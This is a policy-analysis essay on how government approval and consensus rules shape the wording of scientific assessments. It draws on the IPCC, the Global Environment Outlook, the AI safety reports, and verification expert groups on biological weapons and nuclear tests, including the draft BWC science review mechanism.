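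A more recent comparison is more favourable to the IPCC. Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, evaluated the assessment whose summary governments approved in Madrid. Its middle projection implied that the sea would rise by about 8 centimetres over the next thirty years, and it rose by about 9. But the projection underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by about 2 centimetres, and the total was nearly right only because it overestimated the other contributions by about 1 centimetre.

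The IPCC has also overstated dangers. A chapter of the 2007 impacts report gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. In 2010, the IPCC acknowledged that the estimate was poorly substantiated. The report's summary did not include that claim, but it did include another, that rain-fed crop yields in some African countries could fall by as much as half by 2020. The InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies that reviewed the IPCC's work in 2010, found that some high-confidence statements in the impacts report had little evidence behind them. China and Saudi Arabia had accused the same report's summary of overconfidence. These mistakes show that a request for lower confidence can be reasonable, though not that the two governments were right about the disputed sentence.

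Temperature projections have also missed in both directions. In 1990, the IPCC expected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions continued to grow unchecked, and the actual rate was lower. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, attribute that error mostly to a smaller increase in greenhouse gases than the scenario assumed, rather than to an overly sensitive model. Brysse and colleagues accept that overprediction happens and argue only that it is rarer than underprediction. Nobody has tested that claim on a random sample of findings, and researchers looking for excessive caution will naturally start with the cases where it did the most harm.

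### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Scientists may be cautious by habit, or because they know which governments will read the draft. *Inside the IPCC* reports that authors commonly censor themselves while editing the summary, and that statements which drew hostile comments in the written review are likely to disappear.

The authors had both scientific and tactical reasons to drop one chart in this way. Before the 2022 session on cutting emissions, they removed a figure that rated how feasible various options were. The research on feasibility was fairly new to the IPCC, no previous summary had contained such a chart, governments had sent hostile comments, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about it. Scientific caution about the new research could explain the removal on its own, and so could a wish to avoid conflict with governments. The impacts summary kept a similar figure,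 which governments approved after some argument, so the authors may have conceded more than they had to.

Comparing the summary with the chapters would reveal this loss, but not whether doubt or fear of a dispute caused it. The same fear may also affect the chapters, since many of the same people write both texts. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues found equally cautious language in the 2013 summary and its underlying chapters. Scientists' natural caution could explain this, but so could a learned habit of avoiding disputes from the start.

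The treatment of sea level in 2021 partly helps to distinguish scientists' own caution from the effect of government approval. In the summary on physical science, scientists included a warning that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out with very high emissions, although they had low confidence in it. Governments approved the sentence, so for this finding at least, the approval session did not prevent scientists from describing the extreme case. The same sentence might still have failed in 2007, when scientists had less research to defend it with.

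Authors also prepare fallback wording before they face the delegates. *Inside the IPCC* describes meetings where they worked out "back-pocket options" in case a government objected. When a delegate then obtains a softer sentence, it looks like a concession in the record, but the authors may have been content with that version all along. One author told the researchers that the disputed text had ended up much closer to the "more nuanced but less punchy" version the author had originally written.

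## Assessment bodies with other approval rules

If authors hedge partly because governments will negotiate their words, we would expect scientists to hedge less when they write for bodies where governments have no such power. Several such bodies exist, and some deal with weapons or AI. Governments that give up final approval of the text usually keep control of something else, such as the mandate or the choice of experts.

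| Body | Who writes | Who has the last word on the summary | What governments control |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Volunteer scientists, many of them nominated by governments | Governments, line by line | The outline, the timetable and the election of the scientists in charge |
| IPBES, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel | Selected experts | Governments, line by line | The scope of each assessment |
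| Assessment panels of the ozone treaty | Experts | The experts | The questions they put to the panels |
| Scientific Advisory Board of the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) | 25 experts serving as individuals | The board, which advises the Director-General | The nominations from which the Director-General appoints members |
| International AI Safety Report | Independent experts under a scientific chair | The chair and the writers | Nominations to an advisory panel that comments on drafts |
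| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | The panel | The mandate and the appointment of members |
| UN panel on the effects of nuclear war | 21 experts serving as individuals | The panel | The mandate |

IPBES copied the IPCC's approval rule and has had similar problems. Petersmann (2025), in *Science or politics first*, describes its December 2024 session in Namibia, which he attended as a writer for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. One of the two summaries that governments had to approve covered the links between biodiversity, water, food and health, and its passages on food production, trade and the spread of farmland crossed several countries' "red lines". Approving that summary took twice the planned time, and many participants complained that the added caveats had made the findings less clear.

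The other summary discussed economic inequality and domination over nature as obstacles to change. A working group got through it fairly smoothly, even though it sounds more provocative. In the plenary, a single delegation insisted on amendments because its only delegate had been unable to attend two parallel meetings. The contrast between the summaries supports bargaining theory's prediction that governments will fight hardest over text that affects particular national interests, such as food exports, and less over broad criticism that singles out no one.

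Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires the parties to convene panels of experts, who report their conclusions to the parties. Governments do not approve those conclusions. The technology panel's terms of reference require its experts to seek consensus among themselves and to reflect minority views. A cautious expert can still withhold agreement to get softer wording.

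Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) exists so that the Director-General can give states specialised advice. The board reports to the Director-General, who passes its report to the member states unchanged, with a response on what to do about it. States do not endorse either document beforehand, and they usually have to make a separate decision before a recommendation is acted on.

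Governments that have no veto over a panel's findings may instead object to creating the panel, as happened with the UN panel on nuclear war. The General Assembly created it in December 2024 to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, and its report is due in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all of which have nuclear weapons, voted against creating it but lost because the General Assembly decides by majority. If the decision had required consensus, any one of them could have prevented the study.

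### The two AI assessments

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and its other writers have full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel for the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

The second edition states that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not establish that the models provide such help, and the edition leaves open how far practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, would still stop someone who had good instructions. The writers considered comments from governments but did not need the agreement of the countries where those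 companies are based.

The United States did not back the second edition. Bengio told *TIME* that the US had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to add its name. It could not block a sentence by withholding its support, as it could have by objecting in an IPCC plenary. But the report lost the backing of the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies, and US officials can now treat the report as not theirs.

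States gave the United Nations panel a formal mandate through the General Assembly, which created it in August 2025 and asked for yearly reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The US representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. As with the nuclear war panel, a majority vote let the work go ahead over a powerful state's objections.

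The founding resolution confines the UN panel to the non-military domain. The panel could presumably still examine whether a chatbot helps a lone individual grow a pathogen, but not what AI could add to a state's weapons programme. The International AI Safety Report has no such formal exclusion in its title or structure, but it covers biological weapons under malicious use and has no section on how armed forces use AI. Limiting an assessment's scope takes governments less effort than negotiating its sentences, and someone who reads only the finished text may not notice the limit. Comparing the summary with its chapters would not reveal the gap either, because the limit applies to both.

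### The Global Environment Outlook, 2025

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes its Global Environment Outlook about every five years. Every edition from 1997 until the seventh came with a summary that governments had negotiated line by line, eNCA reported. Governments failed to agree on a summary for the seventh edition at a five-day meeting in Nairobi in October 2025.

Governments had already had several chances to influence the work. The timeline in UNEP's *An Ambitious Roadmap to a Green and Prosperous Future* begins with meetings in September and October 2022 that settled the procedures and the scope. Governments reviewed drafts of the summary between November 2024 and January 2025, and another draft between August and October 2025. After these two rounds of comments, they still disagreed too much to reach agreement.

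Accounts of who objected overlap but do not match exactly. The minutes that eNCA's report draws on record the Saudi and American objections to phasing out fossil fuels, as well as other countries' objections to passages on environmentally harmful subsidies. A *Guardian* article reposted by Witness Radio adds Iran, Russia, Turkey and Argentina to the objectors, and plastics and eating less meat to the disputed subjects, but does not specify which countries objected to which subjects. Argentina, though, had earlier asked IPCC authors to replace "plant-based diets" with vaguer wording. According to The New Indian Express, fossil fuel producers repeatedly tried to weaken text on the energy transition, chemicals, plastics and the reuse of materials.

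Robert Watson, one of the assessment's four co-chairs and a former chair of the IPCC, told BBC News in remarks carried by Kapital FM that the United States did not attend the meeting but joined by teleconference at the end to say it could not agree with most of the report. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, also recalled that the United States was quiet until the end. A government that misses most of a meeting can still use its veto if it joins before the decision. But other delegations had been objecting all week, so the summary might have failed even without the American statement.

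Watson said that a small number of countries had "hijacked the process". The United Kingdom, speaking for 28 countries, complained about attempts to question the scientific nature of the process and said that "science is not negotiable". Andersen was more forgiving, accepting that several governments had significant disagreements and defending their right to dissent.

Part of the difficulty may lie in what governments had asked for. They had agreed that the seventh edition would focus on solutions and give policymakers practical steps for putting policies in place. The New Indian Express reports that the US objected to overreach in both the language and the scope of UNEP's mandate. Petersmann observes that government delegates regularly take such response options as instructions. A finding that subsidies must go is closer to an instruction than a finding that the sea has risen by a certain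 amount, and the Outlook contained more findings of the first kind than an IPCC report on physical science does.

They also seem to have refused to compromise. e-mc2.gr's *U.S., Other Petrostates ‘Hijack the Process’, Derail Consensus on UN Environment Report* attributes the failure to scientists who would not change their findings and governments that would not accept them. In the bargaining model, the authors seem to have reached their floor on so many sentences, or on such important ones, that the whole summary failed.

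UNEP published an executive summary instead, with the authors' names on it. UNEP's *Global Environment Outlook 7* (2025) carries a notice that the views are those of the authors and "do not necessarily reflect the views" of UNEP, which also disclaims responsibility for the text's accuracy. Such notices are common in UN publications, but here the disclaimer means that only the authors vouch for the summary.

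The executive summary takes strong positions. It calls for phasing out and repurposing about $1.5 trillion a year in harmful subsidies for energy, food and mining, one of the subjects that governments had disputed. It identifies vested interests as an obstacle to reform. It also states that the rate of warming is likely to be higher than the central estimates of earlier IPCC projections. A body of governments might not have approved such a bold claim, but newer evidence could explain it equally well. The summary estimates that the benefits of the transformation it recommends would begin around 2050 and reach about $20 trillion a year by 2070. The 2050 date may discourage a minister who wants to act before the next election more than any caveat a delegate could have added.

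Weeks later, in December 2025, governments met again in Nairobi for the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body. Several delegations objected to mentioning the Outlook in a decision about the Assembly's next session, arguing that governments had not approved its summary. Delegates deleted the reference after long discussions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025), although the Bulletin's introduction places the deletion in a different decision, on UNEP's strategy. States that had prevented approval, or others that shared their views, could now cite the lack of approval as a reason to ignore the findings.

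Other governments continued to support the Outlook. Switzerland, speaking for 58 states, regretted the challenges to it and called for science free from political and financial interference. The ministers' declaration welcomed its launch. Iran repeated its reservations. The United States dissociated itself from the declaration and from every decision and resolution of the Assembly, so its rejection extended well beyond the Outlook.

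Governments used similar wording for an IPCC report they had approved. After the dispute over whether to "welcome" the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, that year's climate conference agreed to welcome its "timely completion". In both cases, governments that disliked the findings could accept a sentence about the report's arrival. The 2018 report was not received noticeably more warmly, but because governments had approved it, objectors could not make the procedural argument that others made in 2025.

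### When a major state stays away

By the logic of the bargaining model, a government's departure can strengthen a sentence only if no remaining government is just as reluctant.

The United States sent no delegation to the IPCC session in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. The other delegations agreed on outlines for the next three main reports, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records. They could not agree on when to publish them. Many countries wanted the reports in time for the 2028 global stocktake, in which parties to the Paris Agreement review their collective progress. Petersmann writes that Saudi Arabia, India, South Africa, Algeria and Kenya opposed that timetable, and Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China* also names China, the host.

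The opponents argued that a compressed schedule would leave out research from developing countries and overburden their small delegations. This concern is reasonable, but a slower schedule would also delay findings that some of the opponents might find inconvenient. The session ended with 38 hours of non-stop talks, and many small delegations, especially those of island states and the poorest countries, had to leave before the final decisions. Another session, in Lima that October, also failed to set the dates, according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025). One powerful government was absent, but enough others remained to continue the deadlock.

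The American absence affected staffing as well as the vote. For each working group, the government of the co-chair from a developed country normally pays for the support staff. NASA ended its contract for the staff of the group on cutting emissions, and the group's American co-chair, Katherine Calvin, did not travel to Hangzhou. A government that does not attend therefore loses its veto over sentences but can still make the report harder to write.

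In January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC and IPBES. Scientists at American universities can still write for the IPCC, because observer organisations can nominate authors as governments do, and an alliance of universities has done so. Any state that belongs to the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization can join the IPCC, so a later administration could send delegates again without ratifying a treaty.

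It is hard to tell how the United States' withdrawal will affect the wording of future summaries. The country has at times asked for weaker text and at times, as in the 2007 dispute over confidence terms, proposed the compromise that kept a finding in the summary. Without it, the remaining governments may agree on stronger sentences about some subjects. But the summary will lack the consent of the world's second-largest emitter, which can't be held to words it never accepted. If supporters of a strong summary can't persuade a state with a veto to accept it, they must therefore choose between a text that state will approve and a text without its approval.

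### Do governments use what they have approved?

Defenders of approval argue that governments act on findings they have helped to shape. The most direct recent study, *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, Center for Global Development, 2025), was written for the designers of a planned panel on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. It concludes that people who must act on an assessment should take part in making it.

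They argue that officials learn by reviewing drafts. To comment on a draft, a ministry must read the latest science, consult other departments and decide what the findings mean for its own country. Erlend Hermansen, one of the study's participants, thinks this review already creates "ownership" of the result. In developing countries that cannot afford large national assessments, reviewing drafts may also be the main way officials build expertise.

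But a government can gain all of this without being able to veto individual sentences. Some participants in the study's roundtables thought that approving the outline and reviewing drafts would be enough to win governments' support. De Pryck suggested that the authors could then keep final control of the text. That arrangement is closer to the International AI Safety Report's than to the IPCC's, although governments do not formally approve the AI report's outline.

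The IPCC's attendance figures also weaken the argument that line-by-line approval gives governments ownership of the summary. About 120 of the 195 member governments attend a plenary, and about 40 take an active part. If governments gain ownership by arguing over the text, roughly four-fifths of them gain little. They may still feel bound by a summary that passed without their objection, but the study does not test this.

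The study by Hughes and colleagues also does not measure use, because it does not compare how often governments cite approved and unapproved findings, or whether they change policy afterwards. Hughes and colleagues invited 28 people with experience of the IPCC and heard from 14. They also drew on Hughes's research since 2008, which includes more than 40 interviews. These are well-informed views about how approval works, mostly from people who have spent years inside or close to one organisation. Hughes and colleagues cite the creation of the UN climate convention in 1992 as a measure of the IPCC's success, but concede that the IPCC may not have been the main driver.

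The Paris Agreement's stocktake is better evidence of use, because IPCC reports are a formal input to it. Petersmann thinks that government approval gives those reports political weight in the climate talks. He considers the report of a joint IPCC and IPBES workshop, which neither plenary approved, less authoritative. This is an informed observer's judgement, and nobody has shown that approval alone accounts for the difference. An IPCC assessment is also much larger than a workshop report, and negotiators know its schedule years in advance.

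The same weight gives reluctant governments a reason to contest the reports before they are written. At the 2024 climate conference, the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Group of Developing Countries opposed inviting the IPCC to align its schedule with the stocktake, and wanted more balance between the IPCC and other sources. A report published after the stocktake may contain every finding at full strength but come too late to influence the decision. Measures of dilution that compare two texts would not detect that loss of influence.

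The ozone panels are the clearest evidence that governments will use scientific findings they have not approved. The parties to the Montreal Protocol have tightened its controls several times since 1987, relying on assessments whose wording they did not negotiate. The treaty called for those assessments, and the parties met regularly and could act on them. That link to decisions may matter more than government approval of each sentence. Governments could also accept the science more easily because a few companies made most of the chemicals and substitutes became available.

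### Why the rule cannot be isolated

These bodies differ in almost everything that might affect how strongly they word their summaries. An ozone assessment covers a few families of industrial chemicals, while a climate assessment covers most of the world's economy. The OPCW's board serves a treaty with inspectors and a permanent staff. The International AI Safety Report covers evidence that can become outdated within months, so its writers may hedge more than climate scientists even though no government can block their wording. If its summary were more cautious than an IPCC summary, that would not be evidence that government approval makes a text bolder.

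Governments also choose the approval rule, probably with the stakes in mind. If they insist on line-by-line approval mainly where findings could harm their finances or security, approved summaries will attract more disputes even if approval does not weaken them. The opposite error is also possible. States might leave scientists alone only after narrowing the mandate, as the General Assembly did with AI, and the resulting text would look bold because it omitted the most sensitive subject.

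Dilution is hard to measure across bodies. Researchers have counted calibrated terms in the IPCC's summaries and chapters, but most of the other bodies do not use the same scales, and several have no separate long report to compare with the summary. The effect of a rule on authors' habits is even harder to observe, because scientists move between bodies. Watson, for example, has chaired both the IPCC and IPBES and co-chaired the Outlook. A scientist who learned to avoid "red lines" at the IPCC may keep doing so on a panel where no government can enforce one.

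The seventh Global Environment Outlook allows a closer comparison than any two separate bodies do. Much the same scientists used the same chapters to draft a summary that needed government approval and, about six weeks after the October meeting, to publish an executive summary that did not. A researcher could compare the draft that went to Nairobi with the executive summary sentence by sentence, starting with the passages on fossil fuels, meat, plastics and subsidies. If the later text were stronger on those subjects and unchanged on others, that would be good evidence that the scientists had softened the draft because they expected governments to object. If the two texts were nearly identical, the scientists might never have softened the draft, or they might just not have had time to rewrite it.

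## Technical assessments in which states had weapons at stake

Governments have several times sent experts to agree on technical findings that affected their own weapons. The closest precedent for a BWC assessment is VEREX, a group of government experts that the treaty's parties set up in September 1991 to examine how they might verify compliance with the ban. Every party could take part, and the group had to adopt its report by consensus.

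The experts met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993. In that time, Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a secret biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty. Countries with no such programme also had reasons to be wary of inspections, which might reveal a vaccine maker's trade secrets or the weak points in a country's defences against disease.

### What VEREX concluded

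The group's mandate, reprinted in VEREX's *Report* (1993), required it to look for measures that "could determine" whether a state was developing, producing or keeping banned agents or weapons. The mandate listed six criteria for judging these measures, including the quality of the information they would provide, their cost, their effect on research and industry, and their ability to distinguish prohibited from permitted activities. It also limited the group's report to "a description of its work" from a scientific and technical standpoint.

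Delegations suggested 21 measures, ranging from satellite surveillance and the monitoring of scientific publications to interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring on site. The group listed them all, with the understanding that listing a measure did not imply it was useful. A rapporteur introduced each measure, the delegations discussed it, and the group adopted an evaluation by consensus. The experts then examined five combinations of measures as examples. They stated that these were not proposals for a verification system, which their mandate did not cover.

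| Subject | What the summary report concludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A single measure | Nobody could rely on it alone to determine whether a state was breaking the treaty | How much several measures could establish together |
| Combinations | "Some combinations of some potential verification measures" could provide useful information | Which combinations, and how useful |
| Confidence in compliance | The measures could increase it "to varying degrees" through greater transparency | Whether the increase would be large enough to matter |
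| Feasibility and effectiveness | Difficult to assess accurately for all 21 measures | Which measures would work in practice |
| Overall value | Some of the measures "would contribute" to strengthening the treaty | Which ones |

The mandate was to assess whether measures could determine that a state was breaking the treaty. On that question, the conclusion was only that some combinations of measures could improve the possibility of telling permitted from prohibited activity. The conclusions were more definite about whether measures could increase confidence that states were complying, which is a lower standard.

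The last conclusion also borrows heavily from the mandate. In 1991, the parties had already declared themselves determined to strengthen the treaty's effectiveness and improve its implementation, and had recognised that "effective verification could reinforce the Convention". The final sentence of the conclusions repeats both phrases and adds "appropriate and" before "effective". The experts' own work produced the finding that some measures "would contribute". That finding still has some substance, because governments that opposed verification had agreed that at least some measures had technical value, and because "would" is firmer than the "could" in most of the other conclusions.

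Some of the more specific findings appear in the body of the summary report but not in its conclusions. One was the rapporteurs' finding that declarations, in which states report on their own facilities, were the measure most often worth combining with others. Another came from trial inspections, one held by Canada and the Netherlands at a large vaccine plant and one by the United Kingdom at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three countries reported, as a national finding, that the inspectors' access had not compromised commercial secrets. The conclusions express concern about protecting commercial secrets but do not mention the trials. Two inspections reported by the countries that arranged them were thin evidence, and a careful scientist might also have left them out. But someone who read only the conclusions would not know that the concern had been tested.

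The group's Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, signed a covering letter that is more positive than the report. The letter repeats the finding that some measures would help strengthen the treaty, but omits the limitations that fill most of the conclusions. It also refers to "verification measures" where the report uses "potential verification measures". A minister who read only the letter would probably have thought the experts were more confident than they were.

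None of this proves that bargaining weakened the findings. Unlike the chapters behind an IPCC summary, the detailed evaluations behind this summary also needed the delegations' agreement, so no text shows what the same experts would have written without their governments' approval. The experts also had good reasons for caution, since a lawful vaccine plant and an unlawful weapons plant can use much of the same equipment. Technical difficulty is a weaker explanation for why the group did not name the useful measures, because it had just evaluated all 21 measures one by one.

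National interests also appear in passages that have little to do with detection. Delegations cited the parties' right under Article X of the treaty to exchange equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and insisted that nobody should use the treaty to restrict legitimate transfers. Importing countries have long suspected exporters of using security as a pretext for refusing sales. Their concern was reasonable, but it was a negotiating position, and the consensus rule allowed them to record it in a technical report.

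### What governments made of it

The parties required VEREX to report by consensus, but a simple majority could decide whether to hold a conference on the result. An American summary published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1993) counted 134 parties and called VEREX's work a "consensus report". It ended with President Clinton's promise to promote greater transparency at sites with possible weapons uses, but did not mention any American commitment to verification. VEREX's report could be read as supporting transparency without such a commitment, because its clearest claim was that transparency could build confidence.

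A majority asked for the conference, which met in September 1994. Turkey's delegate referred to the report in calling the meeting a historic opportunity (records of the BWC Special Conference, 1994). In the *Non-Paper of the Chairman of the Committee of the Whole* (BWC Special Conference, 1994), the chairman noted that delegates had welcomed the report and that the conference was the first opportunity to integrate political considerations with it. It was the first formal opportunity, but the passages on trade secrets and transfers show that political considerations had already influenced the text.

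The conference then created an Ad Hoc Group to draft proposals for strengthening the treaty. Its mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), covered "possible verification measures" that the group could include "as appropriate" in a legally binding instrument. The measures VEREX had evaluated were also to be considered only "as appropriate". A government that had joined the consensus in 1993 could therefore still oppose every one of them.

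The negotiations ended without a treaty in 2001, according to UNIDIR's *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (2022). The United States had rejected the draft that July, when its representative argued that the proposed system would improve neither its ability to verify compliance nor its confidence in other states' compliance. In 1993, the United States had agreed to VEREX's conclusion that verification measures could increase confidence. But VEREX had not assessed the system proposed in the draft and had left open how much difference any measure would make, so the United States could reject the draft without strictly contradicting what it had accepted. This weakens the argument that governments feel bound by findings they have approved.

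### Two reports on nuclear tests in 1958

Consensus produced a much firmer text in the summer of 1958. Experts from the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Canada met counterparts from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania in Geneva to study whether violations of a possible ban on nuclear tests could be detected. All three countries that then had nuclear weapons took part, and the decision on whether to agree to a ban was left to their governments.

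The experts jointly concluded in August that an effective control system was technically feasible, although it would have limits. They specified about 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, and estimated that the system would have a good chance of identifying explosions of a few kilotons. The next day, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban.

The experts had very little evidence on underground explosions, most of it from a single American test in 1957. New measurements from American underground tests in October 1958 suggested that explosions would be harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. American officials presented these results in January 1959. Soviet negotiators were unwilling to reopen a conclusion that both sides had accepted, and a second group of experts failed to agree at the end of that year. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the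 atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

If the later measurements were right, the experts had claimed too much, and their report shows that consensus does not always produce understatement. Both sides had some interest in a positive answer, since a negative one would have ended the talks before they began. Agreement also made the error harder to correct, because each side suspected the other wanted to revise the science for political reasons.

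The United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) published its first report in the same month. The General Assembly had created the committee in 1955, when fallout from weapons tests was alarming the public, to assess radiation levels and their effects on health. Its members were scientists appointed by 15 governments, including those of the three nuclear powers.

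The Soviet Union wanted the report to conclude that tests should stop immediately. Most of the committee refused because they considered such a decision political and outside the committee's mandate. The approved conclusions do not call for an end to testing, but they give a reason for one. They say that human health would benefit from ending contamination from nuclear explosions and from avoiding unnecessary medical and industrial exposure.

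This was not dilution, because fallout measurements and leukaemia data could show that tests did some harm, but not that the harm outweighed whatever military benefit a government claimed from them. The committee did face a scientific dispute over whether small doses of radiation cause any leukaemia, and it gave estimates for both possibilities. This kept the higher estimate in the report, whereas a demand for one agreed number might have removed it.

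### Twenty years of agreement on earthquakes

The best example of substantive agreement is the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. The multilateral disarmament conference created it, after a Swedish proposal, to design an international system for exchanging the seismic data that states would need to detect underground nuclear tests. The United States and the Soviet Union were both still testing, and the group worked by consensus.

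The experts specified which stations the network needed, what data those stations should send and how data centres should process them. In three large technical tests of the system, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995, participating countries exchanged and analysed real recordings. The results could help settle disagreements about what the network could do. When states negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they based its seismic network on the group's work. The network operates even though the treaty has still not entered into force.

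Military interests delayed the work. For years, the Soviet Union resisted the routine exchange of full seismic recordings, which contain far more information than a list of arrival times and signal strengths. It dropped its resistance in the mid-1980s, when its policy on nuclear testing changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. The group could then recommend a better system, though the scientific case for full recordings predated the Soviet shift.

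The mandate also excluded the hardest question, which was whether a network would be adequate to verify a ban. The experts were to describe only what it could do. A government could therefore agree that the network would detect explosions above a certain size and still maintain that a treaty needed something better. The 1958 experts had judged adequacy when they called their system "effective", and the agreement broke down when new data cast doubt on that judgement.

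VEREX had neither advantage to the same degree. Its mandate was to examine whether measures could determine that a state was in breach, which is close to judging whether the measures are good enough. Individual states ran its trial inspections, so delegations that had not taken part could treat the results as another state's claims.

### How far the precedents go

Four cases are too few to estimate how often consensus weakens a finding about weapons, and they are not a fair sample, because historians remember these groups for the reports they produced. When states refused to begin an assessment, or abandoned one before it had a text, they usually left no document to study. States probably do this more often when the stakes are highest, so a list of completed reports will make agreement look easier than it is.

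The experts in VEREX, the 1958 conference and the seismic group all worked under some form of consensus, with weapons at stake, yet their results ranged from vague conclusions to a detailed design for a network. Consensus alone cannot explain that range, and neither can military stakes alone, because nuclear tests mattered at least as much to the states concerned as biological inspections did.

Differences between the subjects are a plausible explanation. A seismometer records an explosion and an earthquake in the same units, and a laboratory in another country can check the recording. Much of the evidence on a suspected weapons programme depends on intentions, documents and access to buildings. But the groups also differed in their mandates, membership and the politics of their time, and there are too few cases to separate these influences. Agreement may last longer when experts describe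 what a method can do and governments decide whether that is enough, but this is only a reasonable guess.

### What BWC parties have agreed about science

The BWC's parties have usually avoided the problem by not agreeing on scientific findings. Their programme for 2018 to 2020 included annual meetings of experts, one of which reviewed developments in science and technology. The pandemic delayed the last of these until 2021. Each meeting adopted by consensus a short procedural report covering matters such as attendance, topics discussed and papers received. The chair compiled the substance of the presentations and proposals in an annex.

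The annexes could be informative because they did not need consensus. The chair wrote them on their own responsibility, and the meetings recorded that the annexes had no agreed status, so they could include contradictory proposals. A government could also ignore any finding it disliked without having to get it deleted. Governments that rejected the Global Environment Outlook similarly pointed to its lack of an approved summary.

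The parties are supposed to turn such material into shared conclusions at the Review Conference, which normally meets every five years. Article XII of the treaty requires the review to take account of new scientific and technological developments. The Ninth Review Conference, at the end of 2022, decided on future work but could not agree on the customary article-by-article review of how the treaty was operating. The main obstacle was a dispute over Russia's allegations about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, which other states rejected. A dispute about another subject therefore kept the parties from agreeing on a whole section of text, including whatever it would have said about science.

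That loss differs from the case the bargaining model describes, in which one reluctant state resists one strong finding. The scientific passages could have been acceptable to everyone and still have been lost along with the disputed ones.

The conference agreed "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review science and advise the parties, and gave the design to a Working Group that also decides by consensus. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference, later described its outcome as a collective achievement "against all odds".

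### Who would write the new reports

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (October 2025) proposes two standing bodies. The Review Group would be open to one expert from each party and would produce a broad annual review. The Reporting Committee would have up to 25 members, appointed by the Review Conference from governments' nominees but serving as independent experts. The committee would take account of the Review Group's text and write a report with findings and recommendations. Members could come from universities, companies, research institutions or military organisations.

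Delegates have revised the draft repeatedly since then. At the Working Group's ninth session, in August 2026, they settled several points but postponed a decision on the most important one.

| Stage | October 2025 draft | After the August 2026 session |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing topics | The Review Conference sets broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics | The Review Conference assigns topics, and the parties may approve additional ones |
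| First review | The Review Group adopts it by consensus, with minority views included | Role of consensus unresolved |
| Report with findings | The Reporting Committee adopts it by consensus, with minority views included | Rules for replacing members agreed, role of consensus unresolved |
| Delivery to governments | Both texts go to the next annual meeting | Annual reports go to the parties through the Review Group, and the Review Conference gets a five-year compilation |

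The 2025 draft contains no equivalent of an IPCC plenary, so its formal design resembles the chemical weapons board more than the IPCC. But the experts would need to reach consensus among themselves, so a government might still be able to block agreement if the expert it had nominated was willing to object on its behalf.

The provision for minority views could make a veto less damaging. If 24 members think a new technique makes a toxin easier to produce and one disagrees, the report could state both the majority's finding and the objection, as an IPCC summary occasionally does in a footnote. But the draft requires consensus on the report as a whole, and it doesn't specify what happens if the dissenting member rejects a separate statement and insists on deleting the finding. The outcome would depend on the chair and on custom, at least until the bodies had adopted a few reports.

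The Working Group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, set the role of consensus aside on the first day so that delegations could make progress elsewhere, but the issue came up again almost immediately. According to the United Nations transcript of the 18 August meeting, which was produced by speech-recognition software, he asked delegates to accept a paragraph on renewing the mechanism's mandate "except by consensus". Russia agreed to accept the paragraph without those words for the moment. It then withheld approval of several other paragraphs, including one on appointing the bureau that would run the mechanism, until delegates had settled a paragraph elsewhere in the draft. The chair told Russia that he thought it was the only delegation with that position.

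Renewal of the mechanism matters as much as the rule for adopting its reports. Under the 2025 draft, the mechanism's mandate would expire unless the next Review Conference renewed it. If renewal needs consensus, the experts would write their reports knowing that a single government that disliked five years of findings could end the mechanism without disputing any of them.

### The argument over who receives the reports

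The same afternoon, delegates spent about half an hour on which meeting should consider the committee's annual reports. Russia wanted them to go to the Review Conference. It argued that Article XII assigns the review of science to that conference, and that an additional report would be superfluous. Cuba also saw no need for the extra report. The United Kingdom objected that holding five annual reports until the conference would seriously undermine the value of advice on emerging science. The United States proposed annual reports to the Meeting of States Parties, with support from France and Germany.

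Iran proposed instead that the Reporting Committee submit a consolidated report to the Review Group, which would consider it and send its own advice to the Review Conference. Germany pointed out that the Review Group might already have met by the time the committee finished. The proposal would also have placed the Review Group, with an expert from every willing party, between the 25 authors and the governments they were advising.

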